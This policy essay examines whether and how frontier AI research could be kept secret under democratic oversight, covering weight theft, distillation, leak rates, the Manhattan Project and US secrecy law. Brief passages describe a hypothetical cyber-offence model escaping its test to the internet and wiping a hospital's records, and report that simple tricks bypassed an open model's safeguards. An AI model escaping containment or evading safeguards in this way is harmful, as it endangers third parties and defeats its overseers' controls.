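# Keeping Frontier AI Research Secret in a Democracy

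## What would be kept secret, from whom, and what democracy requires

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A few companies, most of them American, do most of that work. They run very large amounts of data through specialised chips, and a training program adjusts billions of numbers until the model can answer questions, write software or work through a long task. Because these abilities are also useful to armies, spies and thieves, some people want a lockdown of the field, meaning legal and physical measures that confine frontier AI research, its results and its models to approved people and places.

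Democratic governments already keep many secrets, such as troop positions and the names of undercover agents. They rely on legislatures, courts, the press and independent experts to catch officials who use secrecy to cover up a mistake or a crime. If frontier AI research were kept secret, those same institutions would have to check work that few outsiders understand and that private firms mostly carry out. How hard that would be depends on what is kept secret. "AI research" covers at least six things, and the people harmed by secrecy can be quite different for each.

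### Six things that could be secret

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, points out that a finished model is a large file on a server, so a thief who copies the file has the model. Keeping weights secret has little effect on most people, since they can still use the model through a website. It hinders scientists who want to study the model's inner workings and firms that want to run or modify their own copy.

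Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models more capable. They are often short enough to remember. Aschenbrenner compares them to the methods of a trading firm, which could lose its advantage through an hour's conversation with a competitor. Protecting such secrets means restricting what the people who know them can publish, whom they can talk to, and where they can work next. These restrictions mostly affect researchers, along with everyone who would have built on their results or found errors in them.

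Secrecy about a model's capabilities, or what it can do, affects those who need to prepare for them. A hospital that doesn't know a model can find flaws in its software has no particular reason to fix them urgently. Safety evidence includes test results, accident records and the safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If a developer withholds this evidence, people exposed to the model's failures cannot judge their risk, and other developers may repeat its mistakes.

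That leaves the rules developers must follow and the decisions of those in charge. Secret rules are a problem for the developers who must obey them and for voters, who cannot object to rules they have never read. Elections, hearings and newspapers exist so that the public can examine officials' and developers' decisions, including who approved a training run, who got early access to a model and which warnings an official overrode.

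The six overlap. A safety report may reveal the method being tested, and a rival who hears that a model can do something learns that it is possible. Still, a foreign laboratory gains a great deal from stolen model weights and very little from learning which minister signed a form.

### Why people want a lockdown

Aschenbrenner's main concern is China. If American laboratories could protect their algorithmic secrets, he argues, the advantage could equal having ten to a hundred times as much computing power. In his view, a lead of a year or two would leave time to make very powerful AI safe, while a lead of a month or two would push both countries into a race with no room for caution. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that Aschenbrenner's forecast of human-level AI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. But the case for secrecy doesn't depend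 on that date. Its weakness is the assumption that whoever has the lead will use it to work on safety. Secrecy may protect the lead, but it doesn't require anyone to slow down, and if the safety evidence is also secret, outsiders can't tell whether anyone has.

Theft by criminals and terrorists is a narrower worry and calls for less secrecy. A thief with the weights can run the model without its safety measures. On a scale of security levels from 0 to 4, taken from a Google DeepMind policy, Aschenbrenner puts the protection needed against well-resourced criminals at about 1.5 and against the most capable states at 4. He notes that Google DeepMind admitted in 2024 to being at 0. Protecting the weights does not require hiding research from the public. But a criminal who can rent a model has no need to steal it, so anyone with this worry will probably want control over release as well.

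Other people want to prevent the dangerous research altogether. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) fear that AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task could cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they draft a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress towards such AI, possibly for decades. The treaty would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and would require approval and monitoring for training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴.

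A limit on computing alone would not hold for long, because better methods keep reducing the computing needed for a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of a threefold reduction each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take fewer than 10²², the level below which the draft requires no approval, in a little over four years. The draft therefore also restricts research. Its Article VIII requires countries to prevent prohibited research within their borders and forbids them to fund, teach or publish it.

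This secrecy is unusual because it is meant to keep the knowledge from everyone, including a country's friends and its own scientists as well as its rivals. Scher and colleagues want the restriction to be narrow and exempt work on particular applications such as medical diagnosis, but their draft lets an international body change what is restricted as conditions change. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a workshop paper on how inspectors might check such a halt, leaves open which research a treaty should restrict. People subject to the ban therefore cannot yet tell what it would forbid.

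Scher and colleagues admit that their plan could serve an authoritarian government. They reply that the present course is worse, because it may leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology. They may well be right, but a government would still need oversight even if it were the lesser danger, and they offer only a short list of ways to provide it: multilateral controls, narrow authority and transparency measures.

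None of these motives is much reason to hide the rules or the decisions. A halt needs public rules, because scientists cannot avoid research they do not know is prohibited. The case for a lockdown is strongest for weights and algorithmic secrets, and officials who extend it to all six objects need a further argument.

A lockdown would add to secrecy that already exists. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that nearly everything had been published until a couple of years earlier, and that the leading laboratories had since stopped publishing their advances. Companies do this to stay ahead of each other, without any government order. A company can also use a model internally before the public knows it exists. American freedom-of-information law covers federal agencies, so a citizen cannot use it to demand a private developer's files. Government secrecy might give access to legislators and inspectors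 who now see nothing, or it might add criminal penalties for employees who occasionally tell the public something.

### Authorising a secret in public

Citizens can have reason to want the same policy both kept secret and disclosed, as the political theorist Dennis Thompson explains in "Democratic Secrecy" (1999). Some policies they would support stop working once everyone knows about them. *Necessary but Illegitimate* (Mokrosinska 2022) gives the example of police who want to infiltrate a criminal network and cannot announce where they will place their agents. But citizens cannot hold officials to account for a policy they know nothing about.

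AI produces cases of this kind. Suppose officials learn that a company's new model can break into the control systems of power stations. They cannot publish the method, but without it voters will struggle to judge whether the officials were right to let the company sell the model.

Thompson's answer was that the content may stay secret if the decision to keep it secret, and the rules for doing so, are public. He called this second-order publicity about first-order secrecy. *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), his earlier book with Amy Gutmann, states the test more exactly. A government may hide the details of a policy, but not the policy itself or the fact that it is hiding details. Citizens must have the chance to approve the policy beforehand and to review the details afterwards. Sagar's 2007 article *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* applies the test to secret prisons. A government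 that wanted them would have to win public approval for having them, but would not have to say where they are.

On Mokrosinska's account, even great danger would not let a government skip that step. Aschenbrenner and Scher and colleagues both argue from necessity, but she replies that necessity shows, at most, that a state has something to gain from secrecy, not that anyone gave it the authority. People also disagree about whether an emergency exists and how much secrecy it calls for, and secrecy prevents the debate that would settle the question. The US National Security Agency's surveillance programme, which Edward Snowden exposed, rested on judgements about risk and privacy that reasonable citizens could dispute but had no opportunity to. Mokrosinska allows that events may vindicate a secret act, but holds that it still falls outside the state's democratic authority. A post on the Blog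 of the APA (2026) similarly argues that a government claiming emergency power to break its usual limits must be able to name the principles that permit this.

The objection is especially strong for AI because experts disagree about the danger, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. They base their case on the view, which they attribute to many experts, that the chance of extinction is around 10 per cent. If that is a good reason for a lockdown, legislators can hear it in open session, because nobody has to reveal a training method to explain it.

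### Deep secrets and dependent overseers

Public authorisation can be so vague that it authorises nearly anything. *Deep Secrecy* (2010), by the legal scholar David Pozen, offers a way to tell when this has happened, adapting a distinction that the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele drew in 1988. A secret is shallow if people know that it exists but not what it contains, and deep if they do not know that it exists. Suppose an agency holds photographs of detainee abuse. Citizens who know that the agency is withholding photographs can sue, complain or vote, but they can do nothing if they have never heard of any photographs. Unredacted's *What Is Deep Secrecy* (2010) applies this to freedom-of-information requests, noting that it is hard to ask for a document when you have no idea that it exists.

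In government, the line between deep and shallow secrets is unclear because some officials know a secret that others do not suspect. Pozen therefore measures depth by how many people know, what sorts of people know, how much they know and how early they learn it. If the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) were plotting to assassinate a foreign prime minister, telling another twenty intelligence officers would make little difference, but telling a handful of Justice Department lawyers might end the plot, because their main duty is to enforce the law. Even if the public heard of the plot the day after the killing, the secret would still have been a deep one, since nobody outside could have influenced the decision.

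The security precautions that Aschenbrenner recommends would deepen a laboratory's secrets by the first of Pozen's measures, the number of people who know. Aschenbrenner says that perhaps only dozens of people at a laboratory need the details of a given breakthrough, and that the laboratory should vet, separate and closely monitor them. Pozen's point about the sorts of people who know suggests a way to recover some of the lost accountability. Three outsiders with different employers and different duties add little to the risk of a leak, and they may do more for accountability than another hundred of the laboratory's own engineers.

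Whether a secret is shallow or deep also depends on how it is described. During the Second World War, Pozen observes, everyone assumed that the American government was developing weapons, but hardly anyone could have guessed that it was developing an atomic bomb. The bomb was a shallow secret if described as weapons research and a deep one if described as nuclear research. A statute that permits "classified AI work" creates the same ambiguity. The legal scholar Jenny-Brooke Condon argues that shallow secrets can also conceal illegal conduct, so someone still has to examine what is being hidden.

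In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), Rahul Sagar doubts that oversight by legislators and judges will help as much as one would hope. They lack the relevant information and the means to work out what harm its disclosure would do, so they often defer to the officials they are supposed to check. The Claremont Review of Books quotes Sagar's conclusion that the executive has a "stranglehold" on national security information, which leaves little reason to expect lawmakers to uncover what a president has concealed.

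Sagar's 2007 article argues that giving a legislative committee access to state secrets moves the danger of abuse to the committee without removing it. Officials can defend a policy with evidence they decline to show. Alberto Gonzales, then US Attorney General, said that warrantless surveillance had helped to protect the country from terrorist attacks but that examples were classified. Citizens could rely on a committee with access to check such claims, but most members of the Senate intelligence committee learned of that surveillance from the news. Even if a law forced the executive to share everything, the committee would do its own work in secret. Members from the president's party might cover for him, members from the other party might exploit what they learned, and citizens could not tell which was happening.

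Part of the objection concerns access to information, and Sagar concedes that some countries, including Germany, Norway and Canada, give their legislatures and courts more of it. The harder part concerns trust, which better access alone does not resolve. Sagar argues that citizens cannot know when secret oversight has worked, not that it always fails. With AI, developers hold much of the information, so an inspector might get around an unhelpful ministry by going to the company, but she would then depend on the company instead. Once a model is on sale, anyone can test it and compare the results with what the overseers reported, but the public can't do this before a model is released, or if it never is.

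### Four questions and a secret training run

Much of what these writers ask of a secret comes down to four questions.

1. Did someone with the right to do so authorise the secrecy in public?
2. Does anyone independent see the content?
3. Can a person harmed by the secrecy appeal?
4. Does the secrecy end?

The demand for authorisation rests on Thompson's argument, while Pozen and Sagar explain why an independent reader matters and why independence is hard to achieve. A right of appeal protects individuals whose interests a majority may ignore. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (Mokrosinska, 2018) describes a case in which an appeal succeeded. A Belgrade organisation asked Serbia's intelligence agency for classified information, the country's Information Commissioner ordered the agency to release it, and the agency refused. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights found that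 the refusal breached the European Convention on Human Rights.

Jeremy Bentham held that for any secret, one can name a point after which publishing it no longer does harm. Sagar notes that Bentham made exceptions for defence and foreign relations, and that the executive usually decides when that point has come. For example, shortly before Ronald Reagan's papers were due to open, President George W. Bush issued an order that let a sitting president withhold the papers of earlier presidents.

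In a hypothetical secret training run, a government pays a company to build a model that finds weaknesses in foreign computer networks, and three hundred people work on it in a guarded data centre. During a test, the model reaches the open internet and destroys a hospital's records. An engineer who had warned of this loses her job. Meanwhile, a university scientist working alone discovers the same training method, and the government orders him not to publish it.

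Whether the secret training of an AI model to break into networks has been publicly authorised depends on what the legislature voted for. A line in an intelligence budget is not enough, because voters who approve spying have not necessarily approved this kind of training, a problem the atomic bomb also illustrates. A statute that permitted secret training runs for this purpose, and required the government to publish how many it had commissioned each year, would come much closer to public authorisation. Foreign spies would learn little from it that they did not already assume.

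The company's safety team and the ministry that commissioned the model both see the content, but neither is independent. A judge who reads a summary written by the company is formally independent, but she is in the position Sagar describes, since she knows only what the company chose to tell her. She would be better informed if she had two engineers of her own and the right to choose the tests and interview staff in private.

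The scientist knows about the order against him and can challenge it if a court will hear the case. The engineer knows why she lost her job, but she may not be able to tell a lawyer who lacks a clearance. The hospital's managers don't know what caused the harm, so they can't use a right of appeal until someone tells them there is something to appeal. The independent overseer therefore needs a duty to notify those harmed as well as a right to inspect.

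Secrecy should end at different times for different parts of the work. The weaknesses found in foreign networks lose their value once the owners repair them. The training method can be published when rivals have it, which the university scientist's paper suggests may be soon. The weights could stay secret for as long as the model is dangerous, since voters have little need of them when deciding how to vote. But voters need to know about the decision to run the test over the engineer's warning while the officials who made it are still in office. These dates mean little if the ministry can extend the secrecy by its own signature. A rule that secrecy lapses unless a judge renews it would make the ministry come back and give its reasons.

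## Whether AI research can be kept secret at all

A date for ending secrecy is of little use if rivals already have the method, so anyone considering a lockdown needs to estimate how long a secret would last. That depends on how it gets out. Thieves can copy the weights, spies can recruit engineers, engineers can take jobs elsewhere, and companies can publish their methods. Customers can train a copy on a model's answers, and scientists elsewhere can have the same idea. A lockdown could make weights much harder to steal, and it could somewhat slow spying, job changes and publication. It can prevent copying through answers only by keeping the model away from customers, and it can do very little to stop independent discovery.

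### Theft of the weights

Weights are the easiest part to guard because they are bulky and sit in known places. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026) gives the size of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone may download, as about 1.56 terabytes. Copying that much data would take about a day and a half at 100 megabits a second. If the data centre limited outgoing traffic to 1 megabit a second, it would take about 144 days, which would give somebody time to notice. A thief also needs hardware to run the model. One recommended set-up for Kimi K3 uses 64 or more specialised chips. A criminal gang might struggle to find that many, but a state would not.

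In 2024 the American research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from government, security firms and AI companies, and defined five levels of protection for weights. Each level names the attacker that a developer could probably keep out:

1. amateurs;
2. professional hackers looking for an easy target;
3. criminal syndicates and disloyal employees;
4. the routine operations of the most capable states;
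5. the same states when the theft is a top priority.

A study co-written by the chief executive of the security company Irregular set out 38 ways of stealing model weights, according to the company's summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. Before the study appeared, Meta's first Llama model had leaked online in 2023, and the head of the French developer Mistral had confirmed another leak in January 2024.

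Nobody can say with confidence where developers stand on this scale in 2026, because they do not publish it. A speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, made the same point and said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own laptops. The first draft of a standard for the top level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in 2026, so probably nobody has built a data centre to meet it. Developers may well be able to keep out amateurs and ordinary criminals, but none has shown publicly that it could stop a determined state from stealing the weights.

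RAND assumed that a commercial model must stay online for its customers, which limits how far a developer can isolate it. A government laboratory with no customers could disconnect its model from the internet entirely. That would keep the weights safest, but no outsider could use or test the model.

### What people carry out in their heads

Methods are much harder to contain. A second RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that they exist in code, documents, chat messages and the memories of everyone who worked on them. It lists 44 ways for a method to leak. The experts consulted for the study thought that human spying and staff mistakes were highly feasible routes for attackers of every class, including amateurs. Encryption cannot stop an engineer from talking too freely at a conference.

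Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that few people hold all of it. They propose five levels of security for methods, to match the five for weights. The lower two are mostly good practice, which they think most frontier developers may already follow. The third adds formal classification of data and a programme to catch disloyal staff. The top two require shielded rooms, vetting to government standards and limits on researchers' travel and communication, and a company might need government help to reach them. They accept that a developer might sensibly protect its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2. But the two kinds of protection are not wholly separate, because a thief who gets the weights can work out some of the methods from them.

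Researchers who change jobs carry knowledge into the United States as well as out of it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a newsletter from a research group that measures AI progress, estimates that early-career pay at OpenAI and Anthropic is about twice that at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Rules that stop people from taking knowledge out would probably deter some of the researchers who now bring it in.

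Developers control publication more directly than any other way their research gets out, and the leading American companies had largely stopped publishing their frontier research before any government asked. This doesn't stop other researchers from publishing. A halt in publication can also suggest that secret work is under way. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb.

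### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the replies. This requires no stolen file or informant. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason through problems. The Chinese developer MiniMax may have taken as many as 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude.

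A distilled copy is usually worse than the original, and a very small one is much worse. On AIME, a mathematics competition, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 per cent, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 per cent. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer match a stronger model with several times less computing. That would not cover the gap in resources, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. To make a model reason well across many fields, developers also have to train it by trial and error on hard tasks, and they cannot get all of that training from another model's answers.

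The Chinese company Moonshot, which had a staff of roughly 300, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought distillation alone could not explain the model's results, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Zvi Mowshowitz was less impressed by the model, but he agreed in *On Kimi K3* that distillation from Claude was clearly part of the explanation and nowhere near all of it. If a developer withheld its best model, Moonshot would lose some help but would still have its own engineers.

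### Rediscovery and the cost of testing

Rediscovery requires no contact with the original developer. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tried to measure how much computing power it takes to come up with a new method. He listed 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. All concern pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of text. For each innovation, he added up the arithmetic operations in all the experiments in the paper that introduced it and recorded the total speed of the hardware used. He then counted how many of the innovations would have been possible under various limits on computing power.

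About half of these advances would have been possible with eight H100s, the Nvidia chips that many developers were using at the time, which fit in a single server. About half would also have been possible with no more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, came from experiments on one machine with eight older chips. Research on this scale is hard to police. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a cluster of eight H100s is effectively undetectable because no known method would reliably find every such cluster in the world.

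The figure of one half is rough and could be too high or too low. Barnett could count only the experiments that researchers reported, so he missed failed attempts and much of the later testing. On the other hand, researchers short of chips would have used them more carefully, so a limit might have blocked fewer than half. He also left out the later stages of training and all the unpublished work at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which is the work a lockdown would mainly cover. Leaving aside innovations that took negligible computing, the number of operations used grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continued, the median innovation in 2028 would need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, which is a good deal harder to hide.

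Having an idea is also different from knowing that it works. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites practitioners who say that many methods that do well in small experiments do badly in large ones, and the benefit of several of the most important innovations changes with the size of the training run. Epoch AI found that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI still used much more computing for experiments than for their final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they could simply copy what had worked elsewhere.

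DeepSeek-V3 is evidence that both methods and chips matter. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares its training, which took 2.8 million chip-hours, with that of a comparable Llama model, which took 30.8 million on better chips. The paper notes that some people doubt DeepSeek's figure. Good methods evidently made up for a lot of missing hardware, but DeepSeek's chief executive said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

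A university scientist with one server may find the same training method as a frontier laboratory but be unable to tell that it matters. This slows rediscovery, but it also makes a leak more valuable. Suppose a laboratory tests a hundred ideas at full scale and five work. The names of those five would fit in a short message, and a rival who read it could skip ninety-five expensive failures.

Even the news that something is possible helps others reproduce it. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other laboratories produced their own within months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. A developer can avoid giving this help only by hiding that the model exists, which would make it a deep secret in Pozen's sense, and voters would not know to ask about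 it.

### How long a lead lasts

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a rough estimate of how long research takes to spread through all these routes together. For each of the best open models, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the date when a publicly available closed model first scored as well. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier open models were two to six months behind at release.

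Other measurements give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI found an average of four months for the first part of 2026, up from about three in its *Open-weight models* for October 2025. On cyber capabilities, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis from October 2026, put the best open model six to seven months behind. The UK's AI Security Institute had found a gap of four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months where the questions were public and eight to ten where they were private. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so the longer gap probably better reflects ordinary use.

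Anthropic has tried to use such a gap deliberately. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find weaknesses in software and build complete attacks on them without human help. It described the model's abilities publicly but gave access only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Five months later Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that Zhipu AI had released an open model with strong abilities of the same kind. In their simulated tests, simple tricks got past the new model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but the timing they report agrees well enough with the British and Epoch AI estimates.

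These gaps only approximate how long a secret lasted. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the secret lasted longer than the gap. It may also have lasted less time, because a Chinese laboratory can know a method for months before it has the chips to use it. A laboratory can also match a score using a different method. Distillation from released models shortens the gap too, and a lockdown that also covered model releases would prevent this.

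Even so, the gap is much shorter than supporters of a lockdown hope for. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead of one or two years in which to make powerful AI safe, so secrecy would have to make the four-month lead three to six times as long. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) think an attempt to lock up the knowledge will probably fail and will hold back American progress. They base this on how quickly the transformer spread after 2017, but that is weaker evidence than it looks because Google published the transformer. The record since companies stopped publishing suggests that keeping a new discovery secret gives a lead of some months. That is enough time for a hospital to repair its software, but it is much less clear that it is enough to solve an open scientific problem about AI safety.

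### The chance that nobody talks

A simple calculation shows why so much depends on the number of people who know. Suppose *N* people share a secret, each has a chance *p* of leaking it in any year, and they act independently. The chance that one person stays silent for a year is 1 − *p*. For all *N* people to stay silent for *t* years, that has to happen *Nt* times in a row, so the chance of at least one leak is

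1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Nt*).

Over three years, the results are as follows.

| People who know | *p* = 0.0001 (1 in 10,000 a year) | *p* = 0.000004 (4 in a million a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 14% | 0.6% |
| 5,000 | 78% | 6% |
| 20,000 | 99.8% | 21% |

The bottom row is closer to what a worldwide halt on research would involve, since *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* gives tens of thousands as a reasonable estimate of the number of researchers who matter. For a single laboratory, cutting the number of people who know a secret from 5,000 to 500 looks very worthwhile.

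Nobody knows *p*, the chance that any one person exposes the secret in a given year. The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to estimate it in a 2016 article, *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, from three secrets that eventually came out: the National Security Agency surveillance that Snowden exposed, the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left men with syphilis untreated, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. His lowest rate, about 4 in a million, came from the surveillance case, and the FBI case gave a rate some sixty times higher. For 5,000 people over three years, these rates imply a chance of a leak anywhere from 6 per cent to about 97 per cent.

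Three cases are too few to settle the question, even if they agreed. Grimes had to use secrets that came out, and leaving out the best-kept ones biases the leak rate upwards. He also had to guess how many people knew each secret. For the surveillance programme he used 30,000, roughly the agency's whole staff. If far fewer people knew, the rate per person was far higher. Finally, he counted public exposure, whereas a state that wants AI secrets will try to get them undetected.

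Spying also breaks the assumption of independence. A foreign service looks for the people who know most and are easiest to persuade or threaten, rather than waiting for one of 5,000 people to talk at random. Its recruits can then introduce it to others. A single intrusion into a shared computer system can also expose everybody's work.

This matters for the advice to cut numbers. Imagine that 4,990 of the 5,000 would never talk, while ten senior researchers, whom a foreign service is actively pursuing, each have a 2 per cent chance of leaking each year. The average *p* is then 0.00004, and the chance of a leak over three years is about 45 per cent. According to the formula, cutting the group to 500 should lower this to about 6 per cent. But the laboratory can't do without its senior researchers, so they remain among the 500 and the risk stays at about 45 per cent. The cut also leaves fewer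 colleagues who might notice something wrong.

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project is the usual model for a lockdown. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944, and roughly half a million over the whole war because turnover was high. With 125,000 people, three years and Grimes's lowest rate, the formula gives a 78 per cent chance of at least one leak. The real *N* was smaller, since most workers ran machinery or poured concrete without knowing what the work was for.

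The Manhattan Project's secrecy appears to have held against Germany and Japan, but it failed badly against the Soviet Union, an ally at the time. Historians have identified at least five Soviet sources inside the project. Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb, and George Koval worked at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the project enriched uranium. These cases were not all independent. Greenglass was recruited through his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, who already ran a group of spies, while Hall was a teenager who volunteered.

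Dividing up the knowledge did not help much, because Fuchs was one of the people who needed it. He gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, the month before the first test. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was nearly a copy. The Soviet Union still needed four years, largely because it had to find uranium and build reactors. The need for advanced chips might delay a rival in a similar way today, though a rival with data centres would already have some of what it needs.

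American officials did not know how much they had lost. In July 1949 the CIA judged that mid-1953 was the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. Codebreakers led investigators to Fuchs only after the Soviet test, and Seborer's name did not become public until 2019. A government that relied on a secret lead in AI could make the same mistake. It might take risks or delay precautions because it believed it still had a lead that it had already lost.

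Congress knew far less about the project than Moscow did. The project spent about two billion dollars, mostly under budget headings that did not reveal its purpose. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, and two colleagues told three leaders of the House of Representatives about the bomb, and in June they told four senators. A few members who handled appropriations visited Oak Ridge in 1945. In all, perhaps a dozen of the 531 members of Congress knew about the project, and neither chamber had a committee on atomic energy until the Senate set one up in October 1945, after the war.

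Secrecy rules work best on people who respect them. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who was leading an inquiry into waste in war spending, asked about a huge plant in Washington State. Secretary of War Henry Stimson told him it was part of a secret project, and Truman let the matter drop. He received his first full briefing on the bomb on 25 April 1945, thirteen days after he became president. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the bomb, had been passing reports to Soviet intelligence since 1941.

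## Classifying AI research and the law of free speech

Fuchs and his colleagues at Los Alamos worked for the government, so it could tell them what to keep secret. Most people who do frontier AI research work for companies or universities, and ordinary American classification barely applies to them. It is based on a presidential order that covers information produced by the government, its staff and its contractors, or shared with it by other governments. If a university scientist develops a training method with private money, officials can't classify it under that order. To stop him publishing, they need a statute that covers private research and a judge who will enforce it despite the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

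### Laws that reach private research

The strongest such statute is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress revised in 1954. It covers all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, on producing the nuclear material in them, and on using that material to produce energy. Such data are born secret, meaning they are classified from the moment anyone creates them until officials release them. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb from public sources to show how easily others could do it, and the government classified his design.

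*AI “Born Secret”?*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that the “born secret” rule for data about atomic weapons may well apply to AI models, including privately made ones. A model that wrote out a workable warhead design would presumably be creating secret data. But a cheaper way to train models is not data about atomic weapons, so Congress would have to pass a similar law for AI to keep it secret in the same way.

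Such a law would need a boundary that researchers could recognise. In the early years of the Atomic Energy Act, scientists complained that they could not tell what they were free to publish. Officials later partly solved this for research on separating isotopes, the step that makes uranium usable in a bomb. Work on most new methods stays unclassified until it shows a reasonable potential for producing practical quantities. An AI law could likewise ignore small experiments and classify a method once it worked at full scale. But a team with one server cannot test whether its method works at full scale, so it could break the law without knowing it.

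The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers every technology, but only when somebody applies for a patent. It carried into peacetime a power that earlier laws had confined to war, as a federal appeals court explained in *Halpern v. United States*. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, if the government has a property interest in an invention, the head of the interested agency can demand secrecy. Otherwise, the Commissioner of Patents shows worrying applications to the defence agencies. If one of them concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the Commissioner must order secrecy and withhold the patent. An inventor who publishes anyway risks a $10,000 fine and two years in prison.

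A secrecy order lasts a year, and the Commissioner must renew it each time the agency reports that the national interest still requires it. Orders issued during a declared national emergency last until six months after the emergency ends. President Truman's 1950 declaration kept secrecy orders in force without annual renewal until 1979. The owner can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce but, according to the patent attorney Hansen (2026) in *Your patent sucks*, cannot ask a court to lift the order. The owner can also seek compensation, and the agency may pay up to 75 per cent of what it considers fair. An owner who wants more has to prove what the invention was worth, even though the order prevented anyone from selling it.

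*Invention Secrecy Activity*, the Federation of American Scientists' compilation of Patent Office figures, lists 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of the 2024 fiscal year. Agencies imposed 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before, and lifted 40. Hansen gives a later total of 6,543. Many orders concern work that companies do with the government. "John Doe" orders, which apply to private inventors, numbered 25 in 2023, none in 2024 and, by Hansen's count, 18 in 2025.

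*Invention Secrecy Up Slightly in 2007* (Aftergood, 2007) called John Doe orders a constitutional anomaly because they appear to restrict private speech, yet nobody had successfully challenged them in court. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, a married couple with an idea for protecting aircraft from heat-seeking missiles, tried to challenge theirs after the government classified their invention in 2009. They spent five years on appeals and then sued. The government lifted the orders and paid them $63,000 before a court could rule on the constitutional question. AI researchers can avoid the Act by not applying for a patent. A company that wants to hide a training method has little reason to apply, since the patent would make the method public.

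The government can also restrict research through export law, which requires a licence to send certain technical data abroad and treats giving the data to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. A conference talk can therefore count as an export if foreign nationals attend. Physics Today reported that in the early 1980s the government used export rules and a 1981 amendment to the Atomic Energy Act to keep dozens of unclassified papers out of conferences that foreign nationals attended. Several professional societies protested.

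President Reagan then adopted the opposite policy for universities. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually called NSDD-189, states that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Fundamental research means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. If national security requires control, the agency funding the research must classify it, and should decide whether to do so before awarding the grant. The directive relied on a National Academy of Sciences study that found universities accounted for only a minor part of the technology reaching the Soviet Union.

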